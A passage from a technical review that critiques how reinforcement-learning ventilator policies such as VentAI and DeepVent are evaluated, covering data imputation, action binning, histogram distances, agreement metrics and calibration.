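Peine and colleagues estimated how often each variable normally gets a new entry and stopped repeating a value once that interval had passed. They filled the remaining gaps with statistical methods, some of which used values from similar patients. They discarded the ventilation events that were still missing more than half their data after the repetition step, which made up fewer than 1% of all events.

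Yousuf and colleagues carried values forward within an episode of ventilation and didn't mention a time limit for doing so. Where the database didn't mark episodes, they treated a gap of at least six hours between ventilation entries as the end of one. A single PEEP entry could therefore be used for a whole day, as long as other ventilation variables kept being recorded.

This can go badly wrong when the ventilation mode changes. In VentAI's data, a ventilation event starts at a charted set tidal volume and continues as long as tidal volume, PEEP *or* FiO2 is charted again within eight hours. If a clinician switches the patient to pressure control on the second day, there is no longer a set tidal volume, but the event continues because staff still chart PEEP and FiO2. Under the rules Peine and colleagues describe, the old volume would be repeated until its limit and then replaced by an estimate.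 The tidal volume attributed to the clinician at those steps would therefore not be a setting in use.

Repeating the last charted value also makes clinicians look passive. The recorded setting changes only when someone charts a change, while VentAI's output can change whenever one of its 44 inputs does. Peine and colleagues found that VentAI changed settings more often than clinicians throughout the 72 hours, and they treated this as a strength. Some of this difference may come from how staff chart settings.

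### Sorting settings into bins

Many methods need a finite list of actions, so researchers divide each setting into bins. VentAI has seven bins for each of its three settings, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 actions. Yousuf and colleagues used bins that clinicians had defined:

| Setting | VentAI | Yousuf and colleagues, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | six bins of 2.5 mL/kg, from 0 to 15, and one for anything higher | nine bins of 1 mL/kg, from 3 to 12 |
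| PEEP (cmH2O) | one bin of 0–5, five bins of 2 cmH2O up to 15, and one for anything higher | five bins of 4 cmH2O, from 0 to 20, and one of 20–50 |
| FiO2 (%) | six bins of 5 percentage points, from 25 to 55, and one for anything higher | 21–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–100 |

VentAI puts tidal volumes of 5–7.5 mL/kg in one bin, so 5.1 and 7.4 mL/kg count as full agreement, although for the woman of 160 cm those are breaths of 267 and 388 mL. Volumes of 7.4 and 7.6 mL/kg fall in different bins and count as a disagreement, even though for her they differ by only 10 mL.

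Whether two choices agree can depend entirely on the bins. If the clinician sets 60% oxygen and the policy outputs 100%, the choices agree under VentAI's bins but not under the other set. Choices of 42% and 58% agree under the other set but not under VentAI's. VentAI's bins are widest for the patients who need the most oxygen, for whom an error is likely to matter most.

It also matters which bin includes each edge value, because the edges are round numbers, which clinicians tend to choose. Yousuf and colleagues specify that a bin includes its lower edge, so an FiO2 of 40% is grouped with 59% and not with 39%. VentAI's bins seem to include their upper edge instead. Its policy chose a PEEP of 0–5 in 4,399 fewer decisions than clinicians did, or about 27% fewer, so clinicians must have chosen this bin in about 16,200 of the 36,225 test decisions, or 45%. Since the patients' mean PEEP was 6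 cmH2O, it seems unlikely that nearly half of the settings were strictly below 5. The 45% is much more plausible if the bin includes 5 itself, which is a very common setting.

The FiO2 bins fit this reading. By the same calculation, 47% of the clinicians' decisions fall in the 45–50% bin and only 5% in the 50–55% bin, as expected if 50% belongs to the lower bin. Peine and colleagues write that VentAI avoided PEEP settings of less than 5. If the bin edges work as they seem to, it was often avoiding a setting of exactly 5, which is a much less remarkable disagreement with clinicians.

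### Leaving out combinations that nobody used

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings. Yousuf and colleagues use six settings, including the ventilation mode, and their bins allow 26,880 combinations. They kept only the 1,870 (6.9%) that occur in their data. They say clinicians avoid the missing combinations because they are unsafe, which would mean the missing combinations reflect an enormous amount of clinical knowledge.

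Most of the 25,010 missing combinations probably result from how the total was counted. The total of 26,880 is 2 modes × 7 respiratory rates × 10 tidal volumes × 8 driving pressures × 6 PEEP levels × 4 FiO2 levels, where tidal volume and driving pressure each include a "not applicable" bin. But the mode rule allows a real value for only one of these two, which leaves 1,512 combinations for volume control and 1,176 for pressure control, or 2,688 in all. The rule therefore accounts for about 24,200 of the missing combinations. Clinicians could have used the other 818 or so but didn't, and some of those may be missing by chance.

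Yousuf, Li and colleagues published a second version of the work, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, this version starts with 18,144 combinations. Keeping only the observed ones leaves 53.6%, and adding the mode rule leaves 6.9%. These figures are second-hand, and it's a little odd that the final percentage matches the first version's when the starting total doesn't. They support the view that the mode rule accounted for most of the reduction.

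The restriction is also weaker than it sounds. One row out of 1.25 million is enough to keep a combination on the list, even if that row is a charting error. The list is the same for every patient, so low PEEP with low FiO2, a normal choice for someone nearly ready to come off the ventilator, remains available for someone whose saturation is 80%.

Even 1,870 options are a lot to estimate from limited data. Yousuf and colleagues therefore had the Q-network produce one number per bin (37 for the bins above) and add the numbers for the bins in each combination. This assumes that the effects of the settings are additive. For a given patient state, the highest-scoring PEEP is then the same at every FiO2, except where the list rules out the pair. Since clinicians tend to pair the two settings, this assumption may cause some of the disagreements about combinations. Papernotes reports that in the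 2026 version, summing the numbers for each bin accounted for most of the improvement in policy coverage, while the restriction to observed combinations contributed little.

### Turning bins back into numbers

A ventilator needs a single PEEP value, so a person or program has to choose a number from a range such as 4–8. Yousuf and colleagues tested how much this choice matters.

They started with their IQL policy, which outputs exact values for the numerical settings. They sorted its outputs into bins, threw away the exact values, and converted the bins back into numbers by four methods. The bin mode is the value most common in the records, and the bin mean is the average. Gaussian sampling draws a random value near the mode, while uniform sampling draws any value in the bin with equal probability. The table has the policy's coverage after each conversion in the first version, from 2025,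 along with an invented example of a PEEP of 6.5 cmH2O, which falls in the 4–8 bin:

| Conversion | A PEEP of 6.5 becomes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 6.5 (unchanged) | −0.38 |
| Bin mode | 5 | −35.99 |
| Gaussian sampling | a random value near 5 | −262.21 |
| Bin mean | 5.7 | −618.84 |
| Uniform sampling | any value from 4 to 8 | −2452.91 |

The policy's underlying decisions are the same in every row. Even with the bin mode, the conversion alone made the policy's coverage about as bad as EDAC's.

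The mode does best partly because the score is higher for familiar values, and the mode is the most familiar value in the bin. That doesn't make it the best setting for the patient. Uniform sampling, by contrast, is a harsh test. Yousuf and colleagues use it to represent the range of choices clinicians might make, but a clinician who sees "PEEP 4–8" will probably choose 5 or 6 after looking at the patient, and almost certainly not 4.37. They also raise the more realistic concern that showing clinicians a bin could steer them towards a poor value inside it.

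A coverage of −2,453 also doesn't measure danger. The score is a logarithm, and in a single bell-shaped distribution, a setting with a score that low would lie about 70 standard deviations from the centre. No PEEP between 4 and 8 is clinically that extreme. The model behind the score had probably learned very narrow peaks at the round numbers clinicians use, so it treated a PEEP of 5.7 as almost impossible compared with a PEEP of 5.

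The 2026 version seems to support this. Papernotes gives coverage scores of −0.62 for the bin mode and −1.26 for uniform sampling, based on a model of the clinicians' behaviour. The bin mode still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from about 2,400 to 0.64. If the scores use natural logarithms, the uniformly sampled settings are on average roughly half as likely as the modal ones.

Papernotes also reports that IQL trained on bins had lower coverage and a lower estimated return than IQL trained on exact values, so binning does seem to have a drawback. How much this drawback affects patients is unknown. When Yousuf and colleagues tried to estimate outcomes for the four conversions in the first version, the estimates were far too high or diverged for every method except the bin mode.

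## Comparing how often each setting is chosen

Researchers most commonly compare the binned choices of the clinicians and the policy by counting them. They run the policy on every recorded state in the test data, count how often it chooses each bin of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, and plot these counts next to the clinicians' counts for the same states. Each histogram shows the marginal distribution of one setting, pooled over all patients and hours.

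Most of the ventilator papers leave readers to judge the similarity by eye. Total variation distance and earth mover's distance quantify it.

### Total variation and earth mover's distance

The total variation distance adds up the differences between the bars, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the clinicians' decisions that fall in bin i, and qᵢ is the policy's share. Halving corrects for double counting, since moving a decision from one bin to another changes the shares of both. The distance is 0% for identical histograms and 100% for histograms with no bin in common. It is also the smallest share of the policy's decisions that would have to change bins for the histograms to match. *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects* (2022) gives an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the clinicians' share and the policy's share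 for any group of bins.

Two invented policies show the weakness of this measure. The table gives 100 decisions about tidal volume for each column:

| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | Clinicians | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7.5 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 7.5–10 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 10–12.5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 12.5–15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Over 15 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Policy A moved 20 decisions into the next lower bin. Policy B moved 20 decisions into breaths of more than 15 mL/kg, which is more than 855 mL for a woman with a predicted body weight of 57 kg. Both policies have a total variation distance of 20% from the clinicians, because total variation treats the bins as unrelated categories. *Towards an Accurate and Effective Robot Vision* (2025) describes the same problem in image recognition, where a small change in lighting can produce a large distance between two colour histograms.

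Earth mover's distance depends on the order of the bins. Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, define it as the smallest total, over all moves, of the amount moved times the distance needed to turn one histogram into the other. In their example, software that guesses age groups from photographs makes a smaller mistake by taking an adult for a teenager than by taking an adult for a baby, and a measure that ignores order doesn't reflect that difference.

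If the distance between two settings is the number of bins between them, there is no need to search for the cheapest set of moves. *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications* (2009) gives the formula:

EMD = Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the cumulative shares of decisions in bin i and all lower bins. For policy A, these shares differ by 20 percentage points at the lowest bin and are equal at every higher bin, so the distance is 0.2 bins. For policy B, they differ by 20 points at each of three bins, so the distance is 0.6 bins.

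Total variation is the same as earth mover's distance when every move counts equally, however far it goes. Distance matters for ventilator settings, but earth mover's distance doesn't measure harm either. Moving 20 decisions from 7.5–10 mL/kg down to 0–2.5 would also give a distance of 0.6 bins. Researchers could give more weight to moves into dangerous ranges, but they would need to agree on which ranges are dangerous and how dangerous each one is.

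### How VentAI chooses settings

VentAI is the best case to work through because Peine and colleagues published counts as well as plots, although it dates from 2021 and its method is simple by current standards.

They trained it on MIMIC-III, from which they took 11,943 ventilation events in 11,443 patients. They used only the first event of each ICU stay, followed it for up to 72 hours, and left out patients whose clinicians withdrew treatment during that time. They split the data at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, then tested it again on the eICU patients.

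VentAI uses k-means clustering to sort the recorded combinations of 44 patient variables into 650 groups of similar ones, and it treats each group as one state. Q-learning then fills in a table with a row for each state and a column for each of the 343 combinations of settings. For a new patient, VentAI finds the closest group and selects the combination with the highest value in that row. Peine and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times with different random splits of the data and kept the policy with the best estimated outcome, judged by the lower end of each estimate's confidence interval.

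The table has 222,950 cells. The test set has 36,225 decisions, so a training set three times as large has roughly 109,000, which is too few to put one decision in even half the cells. Well over half the cells must have been empty, because clinicians choose a few combinations very often.

### The distances for VentAI

Peine and colleagues list how many more or fewer times VentAI chose each bin than clinicians did in the 36,225 test decisions. For tidal volume, VentAI chose the three lowest bins 15,128 more times in total and the four highest bins 15,128 fewer times. Dividing by 36,225 gives a total variation distance of 41.8%. The other distances follow from the same list:

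| Setting | Total variation | Earth mover's distance (bins) | Average move (bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | 41.8% | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| PEEP | 15.4% | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| FiO2 | 9.8% | 0.17 | 1.7 |

The last column is the earth mover's distance divided by total variation, which gives the average distance per decision moved. VentAI differs from clinicians more on PEEP than on FiO2 when measured by total variation. The two settings are almost equal when measured by earth mover's distance, because fewer FiO2 decisions are moved but they are moved further on average.

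The whole shift in tidal volume is downwards. Each bin is 2.5 mL/kg wide, so VentAI's breaths were about 1.6 mL/kg smaller on average. For PEEP, VentAI mostly moved decisions towards the middle of the range, choosing 0–5 and 9–11 cmH2O less often than clinicians did and 5–9 cmH2O more often. Many of the moves out of the lowest bin may be tiny, since that bin seems to include a PEEP of exactly 5.

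Differences between groups of clinicians give a rough sense of how large 1.6 mL/kg is. The mean tidal volume was 8.3 mL/kg in the MIMIC-III cohort and 7.5 mL/kg in the eICU cohort. Earth mover's distance is never smaller than the difference between two means, so these groups of clinicians were at least 0.8 mL/kg apart. VentAI was therefore at most about twice as far from the MIMIC-III clinicians as the eICU clinicians were. Some of the gap between the two groups of clinicians may reflect their patients' different needs. Peine and colleagues expect that clinicians in newer data would be closer to VentAI.

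The FiO2 distance is probably too low because VentAI's top bin runs from 55% to 100% oxygen. Lowering FiO2 from 100% to 55% counts as a move of one bin, just like lowering it from 50% to 45%. If each bin counts as 5 percentage points, the earth mover's distance is 0.9 points. If the typical setting in the top bin were 70%, the distance would be 1.3 points.

### What relative percentages hide

According to the abstract of the VentAI paper, VentAI chose tidal volumes of 5–7.5 mL/kg 202.9% more often than clinicians did and 7.5–10 mL/kg 50.8% less often. Both figures are percentages of the clinicians' counts. This looks like a clear move towards lung-protective ventilation.

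The paper's tables also contain a rise of 5,119.1% for 2.5–5 mL/kg, which neither the abstract nor the discussion mentions. VentAI chose this bin 2,406 more times than clinicians did. If 2,406 is 5,119.1% of the clinicians' count, clinicians chose it about 47 times and VentAI about 2,453 times. The same calculation gives approximate counts for most of the other bins:

| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | Clinicians | VentAI | Difference | Relative change |
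|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 | 650 | 870 | +218 | not given |
| 2.5–5 | 47 | 2,453 | +2,406 | +5,119.1% |
| 5–7.5 | 6,160 | 18,670 | +12,504 | +202.9% |
| 7.5–10 | 22,470 | 11,060 | −11,415 | −50.8% |
| 10–12.5 | 6,070 | 3,070 | −3,006 | −49.5% |
| 12.5–15 | 690 | 110 | −576 | −83.7% |
| Over 15 | 131 | 0 | −131 | −100% |

(The clinicians' count for the lowest bin is what remains after subtracting the others from 36,225, so it could be off by a few dozen.)

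The largest change in the table is the move towards protective volumes. VentAI chose 5–7.5 mL/kg in 52% of decisions, compared with 17% for clinicians. But it also chose 2.5–5 mL/kg in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 0.13% (47 decisions) for clinicians. Those 47 decisions may come from very few patients. An event has up to 18 four-hour steps, so three patients whose settings didn't change could account for all of them.

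If clinicians chose this bin equally rarely in the training data, VentAI had about 140 examples of it, spread over 650 states and 49 combinations of PEEP and FiO2. Most states would have had none. Where there were examples, a few patients who happened to survive could have produced high values, as in the earlier example of 12 mL/kg. The empty cells are another possible cause, because Q-learning never updates a cell without data and the cell keeps its starting value. If the starting value is 0 and most patients in some state died, the settings that clinicians used there could all have negative values, and the policy would then choose an untried setting because its value is still 0.

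Volumes of 2.5–5 mL/kg aren't always wrong. The recommended range for ARDS starts at 4 mL/kg, and the histogram puts 4.8 and 2.6 in the same bin. Peine and colleagues cite a trial that used about 3 mL/kg in severe ARDS, together with a device that removes carbon dioxide from the blood. Without such a device, the 57 kg woman would get 3.8 litres a minute from 18 breaths of 3.75 mL/kg, less than half the usual 8 to 10 litres. She would need 38 breaths a minute to get back to 8.2 litres, and the main version of VentAI doesn't set the respiratory rate.

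Clinicians seem to have chosen the lowest bin, less than 2.5 mL/kg, about 650 times, which is 14 times as often as they chose 2.5–5 mL/kg. For the 57 kg woman, the lowest bin would mean a breath of less than 143 mL. It's hard to believe that clinicians deliberately chose such small breaths so much more often than the next larger size, so many of these entries are probably charting errors or badly filled gaps. VentAI chose the bin about 870 times, so it may have learned to copy the errors. Peine and colleagues give no percentage for this bin because they left out changes that affected less than 1% of all decisions.

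VentAI gives the same output for every patient in a state, and a state has 56 test decisions on average, so about 44 states would account for all 2,453 decisions at 2.5–5 mL/kg. To investigate these low outputs, a clinician could look through the patients in those states in an afternoon or two.

Relative percentages also distort the results for the other settings. VentAI chose a PEEP of 7–9 cmH2O 53.6% more often than clinicians did, which is 1,508 additional decisions, and 5–7 cmH2O 29.3% more often, which is 4,049. For FiO2, the abstract reports that VentAI avoided values above 55%, with a decrease of 59.8%, and preferred 50–55%, with an increase of 140.3%. These changes amount to 1,353 fewer decisions and 2,602 more, so VentAI chose more than 50% oxygen 1,249 more times than clinicians did, which most readers wouldn't expect from the abstract's wording.

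The absolute change in how often a setting is chosen shows how many decisions the policy would alter. A very large relative change is a sign that clinicians hardly ever chose that setting. Readers can calculate both changes from the raw counts for the clinicians and the policy.

### DeepVent and an unconstrained network

Kondrup and colleagues used the same kind of histogram to argue that DeepVent is safe. DeepVent, too, learned from MIMIC-III and chooses among seven bins each for tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2. A neural network estimates its Q-values directly from 36 state variables, so DeepVent needs no clusters.

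DeepVent was compared with physicians and with a double deep Q-network (DDQN). A DDQN trains one network to pick the best next action and another to supply its value, so a chance overestimate in one network is less likely to enter the target. This reduces overestimation but doesn't prevent it, especially offline. DeepVent is the same DDQN with the CQL penalty added, and both used the same learning rate and discount factor, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the penalty's effect.

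In the histograms, physicians often chose a PEEP of 0–5 cmH2O, and DeepVent chose it most of the time. The DDQN spread its choices over bins up to 15 cmH2O, including some that physicians rarely chose. For FiO2, DeepVent mostly used the same ranges as physicians, while the DDQN often chose ranges that physicians seldom used. For tidal volume, DeepVent mostly chose between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg, while the DDQN often chose more than 15 mL/kg.

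This is good evidence that the DDQN was unfit for use. A policy shouldn't often give breaths of more than 15 mL/kg, and we can judge that without knowing anything about individual patients. The same comparison is much weaker evidence that DeepVent was fit for use, since a policy can avoid such gross errors and still choose badly for particular patients.

Kondrup and colleagues also used different standards for different settings. They counted similarity to physicians as a sign of safety for PEEP and FiO2, but compared DeepVent's tidal volumes with a recommended range of 4–8 mL/kg. DeepVent can't have been very close to physicians on tidal volume. More than half its choices were between 2.5 and 7.5 mL/kg, a range that clinicians chose only 17% of the time in VentAI's test data, which came from the same database. If the physicians in the DeepVent data behaved similarly, the total variation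 distance between their choices and DeepVent's was at least 33%. The guideline is arguably the better standard for tidal volume, but under that standard the histogram supports DeepVent because it differs from the physicians' histogram.

### The test on outlier patients

Kondrup and colleagues then looked at unusual patients. They called a patient an outlier if at least one variable at the start of ventilation was in the top or bottom 1% of its distribution. About 25% of patients met this definition.

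DeepVent's average estimated value at the start of ventilation was below 1, the maximum possible return, for both ordinary and outlier patients, and hardly differed between them. The DDQN's average was above 1 for both groups and higher for the outliers. DeepVent also chose each setting about as often for outliers as for ordinary patients, mostly choosing a PEEP of 0–5 cmH2O and a tidal volume of 5–7.5 mL/kg. Kondrup and colleagues concluded that DeepVent's safety extends to out-of-distribution patients and called it highly reliable on such data.

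The definition of an outlier makes this a mild test. A patient with a very low sodium level and 35 ordinary values counts as an outlier, although sodium has little to do with the choice of tidal volume. The outliers also came from the same hospital as the other patients, and the paper doesn't mention leaving them out of the training data. Patients from another hospital, or with a disease missing from the training data, would be a harder test.

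An unchanged histogram is also ambiguous, because some outliers, such as those with extremely high carbon dioxide, probably needed different treatment. A policy that gave every patient 6 mL/kg, a PEEP of 5 cmH2O and 40% oxygen would pass this test, since its histograms would be the same for outliers and ordinary patients. The published plot shows only DeepVent's settings. Adding the physicians' settings for the same outliers would have shown whether physicians treated them differently.

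Kondrup and colleagues concluded from these results and an estimate of patient outcomes that DeepVent learns to pick settings a physician would agree with. They expected its use to move naturally from decision support to full automation. But pooled histograms don't show whether a physician would agree with the settings picked for a particular patient.

### Opposite results, both counted as good

VentAI and DeepVent learned from the same database, but their PEEP histograms differ. VentAI chose 0–5 cmH2O less often than clinicians did, which Peine and colleagues saw as consistent with the evidence for higher PEEP in moderate and severe ARDS. DeepVent mostly chose 0–5 cmH2O, which Kondrup and colleagues saw as consistent with the usual starting value of 5 cmH2O and the known complications of high PEEP. Both arguments are reasonable, but researchers can apparently find support in the literature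 for quite different histograms.

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes EZ-Vent, a policy trained with BCQ on 21,595 ICU stays from eICU and tested on 5,105 from MIMIC-IV. The policy chooses among 18 combinations of low, medium and high settings. It chose low PEEP and high tidal volumes more often than physicians did, nearly the reverse of VentAI's pattern. Liu and colleagues called the differences desirable because the method isn't meant to duplicate physicians' choices. They suggested that high PEEP with low tidal volume may not be best for every ventilated patient.

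That may be true, but "the policy is close to clinicians" and "the policy differs from clinicians" can't both be evidence in its favour unless something else determines which one to hope for. Researchers could fix this by saying before training which histograms would count as a failure. For example, they could decide to reject any policy that chooses more than 10 mL/kg more often than clinicians do. (The plot also has a labelling problem. The caption assigns blue to physicians and red to the policy, while the discussion has them the other way round. The results section agrees with the caption about which settings the policy favoured.)

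Liu and colleagues improved on the basic plot by drawing separate histograms for patients with low, medium and high SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. This would reveal a policy that treats the sickest patients very differently than physicians do, even if the overall histograms matched. The groups are still broad, though, and three levels per setting are coarse. Merging bins never increases the total variation distance, so coarser bins tend to make a policy look closer to clinicians' choices.

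Yu and colleagues published plots like these as recently as 2026 for their transformer policy, with intensivists in Aachen as a second comparison group.

### What a histogram can detect

Histograms take little effort to make, and gross errors show up in them. If a programmer gives a policy actual body weight instead of predicted body weight, the whole tidal volume histogram may shift. If training fails and the policy gives every patient the same settings, each histogram has a single bar. Histograms also show when a policy often chooses extreme values, as the DDQN does, or shifts towards the edge of the recorded range, as VentAI does with its small breaths.

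Comparing how often each setting is chosen can easily miss rare extremes. Suppose a policy chooses a tidal volume of 20 mL/kg in 36 of 36,225 decisions. Each of those choices could seriously injure a patient, but together they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the total variation distance. On a plot 20 cm high with an axis from 0% to 100%, their bar would be 0.2 mm tall. A list of the policy's highest and lowest outputs would show them. It would also show how extreme the choices in an open-ended bin are, since "over 15 mL/kg" includes both 16 and 30.

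Separate histograms also don't show how settings were combined. A policy could match clinicians' histograms for PEEP and FiO2 but pair high PEEP with low FiO2, which clinicians rarely do. Peine and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also plotting all three settings together. Histograms also omit the order of decisions, so they don't show that VentAI changed settings more often than clinicians did.

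The most important information lost by comparing histograms is which patient received each setting. Total variation gives only the minimum fraction of decisions in which the policy and the clinician chose different bins. For FiO2, VentAI and the clinicians must have disagreed in at least 10% of the test decisions, but the same two histograms could result if they had disagreed in all of them.

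## Comparing choices for the same patient state

Suppose clinicians are ventilating 100 patients, each with a predicted body weight of 57 kg. Fifty have stiff lungs, with a compliance of 25 mL/cmH2O, and the clinicians give them 6 mL/kg. The other fifty have a compliance of 50 mL/cmH2O and get 8 mL/kg. A learned policy does the reverse. Its tidal volume histogram is identical to the clinicians', with 50 patients at each volume, so the total variation distance and the earth mover's distance are both zero. Yet the policy treats every patient differently:

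| Patients | Clinicians: tidal volume, driving pressure | Policy: tidal volume, driving pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with stiff lungs | 6 mL/kg, 14 cmH2O | 8 mL/kg, 18 cmH2O |
| 50 others | 8 mL/kg, 9 cmH2O | 6 mL/kg, 7 cmH2O |

The patients with stiff lungs now have a driving pressure well above 15 cmH2O. In observational studies, patients with driving pressures below that level survived more often.

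Separate histograms for stiff and normal lungs would reveal the problem. They show the conditional distributions, meaning how often clinicians and the policy choose each setting for patients in a given state. In this example, the total variation distance is 0% for all patients together but 100% within each group. But researchers have to split the patients by the right variable. Splitting them by organ failure score, as Liu and colleagues did for EZ-Vent, wouldn't help if stiff lungs were equally common at every score.

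Combinations of settings can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose another 100 patients all have the same charted state, and there are two choices each for tidal volume and FiO2:

| Combination | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mL/kg with 40% oxygen | 0 | 50 |
| 6 mL/kg with 60% oxygen | 50 | 0 |
| 8 mL/kg with 40% oxygen | 50 | 0 |
| 8 mL/kg with 60% oxygen | 0 | 50 |

Low tidal volume and low FiO2 are each common in this patient state, but the clinicians never used them together. Separate histograms of each setting match even within this state, because the policy and the clinicians differ only in how they pair the settings. To see that difference, researchers have to compare joint distributions, which count whole combinations. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) plots physicians' choices on a grid of PEEP and FiO2, which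 makes rare pairs easy to spot. Spotting unusual combinations gets harder with more settings. The six settings in IntelliLung make 15 pairs, and even 15 grids wouldn't show an unusual combination of three settings.

### Agreement and average differences

Patient-level measures compare the clinician's choice with the policy's at the same recorded step. Exact agreement is the share of steps at which both chose the same value or bin. Near agreement also counts choices that differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 1 mL/kg. The mean absolute difference averages the gaps between choices, regardless of direction. The root-mean-square difference squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

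For the patients with swapped volumes, exact agreement is 0% and both kinds of difference are 2 mL/kg. The average signed difference would be zero because the increases and decreases cancel out.

Mean absolute difference and root-mean-square difference can rank policies in different orders. Suppose one policy sets tidal volume 0.5 mL/kg above the clinician's choice for all of 100 patients, while another matches the clinician for 96 patients and is 10 mL/kg too high for the other four. The mean absolute differences are 0.5 and 0.4 mL/kg, so the second policy looks closer, although it would give 18 mL/kg to a patient whose clinician chose 8. The root-mean-square differences are 0.5 and 2.0 mL/kg, so the first policy looks closer, which is more sensible, but a list of the largest gaps would be better still.

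The root-mean-square difference has an odd preference of its own. In the earlier example of 644 patients in the same state, 400 got 6 mL/kg, 200 got 8, 40 got 10 and four got 12. Here are four policies that each give all of them the same volume:

| Policy's volume (mL/kg) | Exact agreement | Within 2 mL/kg | Mean absolute difference | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 93% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
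| 7 | 0% | 93% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 31% | 99% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.6% | 7% | 5.1 | 5.3 |

A tidal volume of 7 mL/kg has the smallest root-mean-square difference from the clinicians' choices, even though no clinician chose it, because this measure is smallest for the value closest to their average. That is harmless here, but it would be more of a problem if clinicians either left FiO2 at 40% or raised it to 100% in an emergency, since the midpoint of 70% would suit neither group of patients.

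High agreement can also be worthless, because a policy can reach it without using any information about the patient. In VentAI's test data, clinicians chose a tidal volume of 7.5–10 mL/kg in about 62% of decisions, so a policy that always chose that bin would agree with them about 62% of the time. The total variation distance between VentAI's tidal volume choices and the clinicians' was 41.8%, so the two can't have agreed on more than about 58% of tidal volumes.

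The F1 score is a partial remedy. It combines two shares for each bin. Precision is the share of the policy's choices of that bin that the clinician also made, and recall is the share of the clinician's choices of that bin that the policy also made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The constant policy has a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1 for the bin it always chooses, so its F1 for that bin is 0.77. Its F1 is 0 for each of the other six bins, and the average over all seven is 0.11. This average gives rare bins as much weight as common ones. But F1 doesn't account for the order of the bins. It also counts the clinician's choice as correct, which is more appropriate for a model trained to imitate clinicians than for a policy meant to improve on them.

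When a policy chooses several settings, "70% agreement" can refer to each setting or to the whole combination. If a policy matches the clinician's choice 70% of the time on each of three settings taken separately, it could match all three at once anywhere from 10% to 70% of the time.

A gap of 2 mL/kg may be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another, and none of these measures reflects that. Roggeveen and colleagues tried to rank disagreements by importance using delta-Q, the Q-value of the policy's choice minus the Q-value of the physician's choice. Delta-Q was small where PEEP was 14 cmH2O or more and FiO2 was 80–100%, and larger at lower settings. They suggest that the lower settings may have more room for improvement.

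Delta-Q is biased in the policy's favour. If a policy picks the action with the highest Q-value, and the same Q-values are then used to score both choices, the physician's choice can never score higher than the policy's unless a rule stops the policy from picking the highest-valued action. An overestimated Q-value for a rare setting would also produce a large delta-Q. The measure is useful for deciding which disagreements a clinician should look at first, but not for determining whose choice was right.

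### How likely clinicians were to make the same choice

Exact agreement compares the learned policy with one clinician's decision, which may not be typical. If one of the 644 patients got 6 mL/kg, a policy that outputs 8 and a policy that outputs 12 both disagree with the clinician. But 31% of clinicians chose 8 for patients in this state, while 0.6% chose 12. The probability of the learned policy's action under the behaviour policy captures this difference.

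Patients rarely share exactly the same values for 26 or 44 variables, so researchers must estimate how likely clinicians were to make each choice. They can group similar states into clusters, as VentAI does, and count the clinicians' choices in each, or count the choices in the 100 records most similar to each patient's. They can also train a classifier to predict the clinician's choice (behaviour cloning) and use the probability it gives each bin. For settings with exact values, a network can output the centre and width of a bell curve for each patient.

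A behaviour-cloning model is also useful as a comparison policy. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2025) used one alongside the physicians' own policy in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*. Suppose a learned policy agrees with clinicians 70% of the time on new patients. If the behaviour-cloning model agrees with them only 72% of the time, clinicians' choices are hard to predict from the chart, and the learned policy is about as close to them as one could expect. If it agrees 95% of the time, the learned policy is departing from fairly consistent practice.

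*Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* (Volkers, 2024) tested several classifiers of clinicians' choices for discrimination and calibration. A classifier discriminates well if it tends to rank the choices clinicians made above those they didn't make. It is well calibrated if its probabilities match the real frequencies. For example, clinicians should have made about 10% of the choices it gave a 10% probability.

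A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration. If it gives 1% to choices that clinicians really make 10% of the time, it may still rank them correctly, but a policy that makes those choices will seem to be choosing actions ten times rarer than they are. The error also carries over into outcome estimates that divide by these probabilities. Calibration is hardest to check for rare choices, which matter most here. Among 1,000 choices with a predicted probability of 0.1%, clinicians should have made about one if the model is right, but a count of zero or three would be little evidence either way.

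Good overall calibration isn't enough either. In the example with stiff lungs, a model that ignores compliance gives 6 and 8 mL/kg a probability of 50% each for every patient, which is perfectly calibrated over the 100 patients. It also gives the policy's reversed choices the same probability as the clinicians' real ones, so the reversal doesn't show, just as it didn't in the histograms. Checking calibration separately for patients with stiff lungs would reveal the problem.

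Clinicians may treat patients in the same recorded state differently because the patients' histories differ. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, plotted the doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) that physicians gave to patients in the same recorded state. The doses varied, which Fang and colleagues attribute to physicians considering earlier events. A behaviour model that uses only the current state cannot distinguish these patients, so it can give a fairly high probability to a dose that no physician would have chosen given a particular patient's history.

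The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities in a state at once:

KL(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × log [ π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) ]

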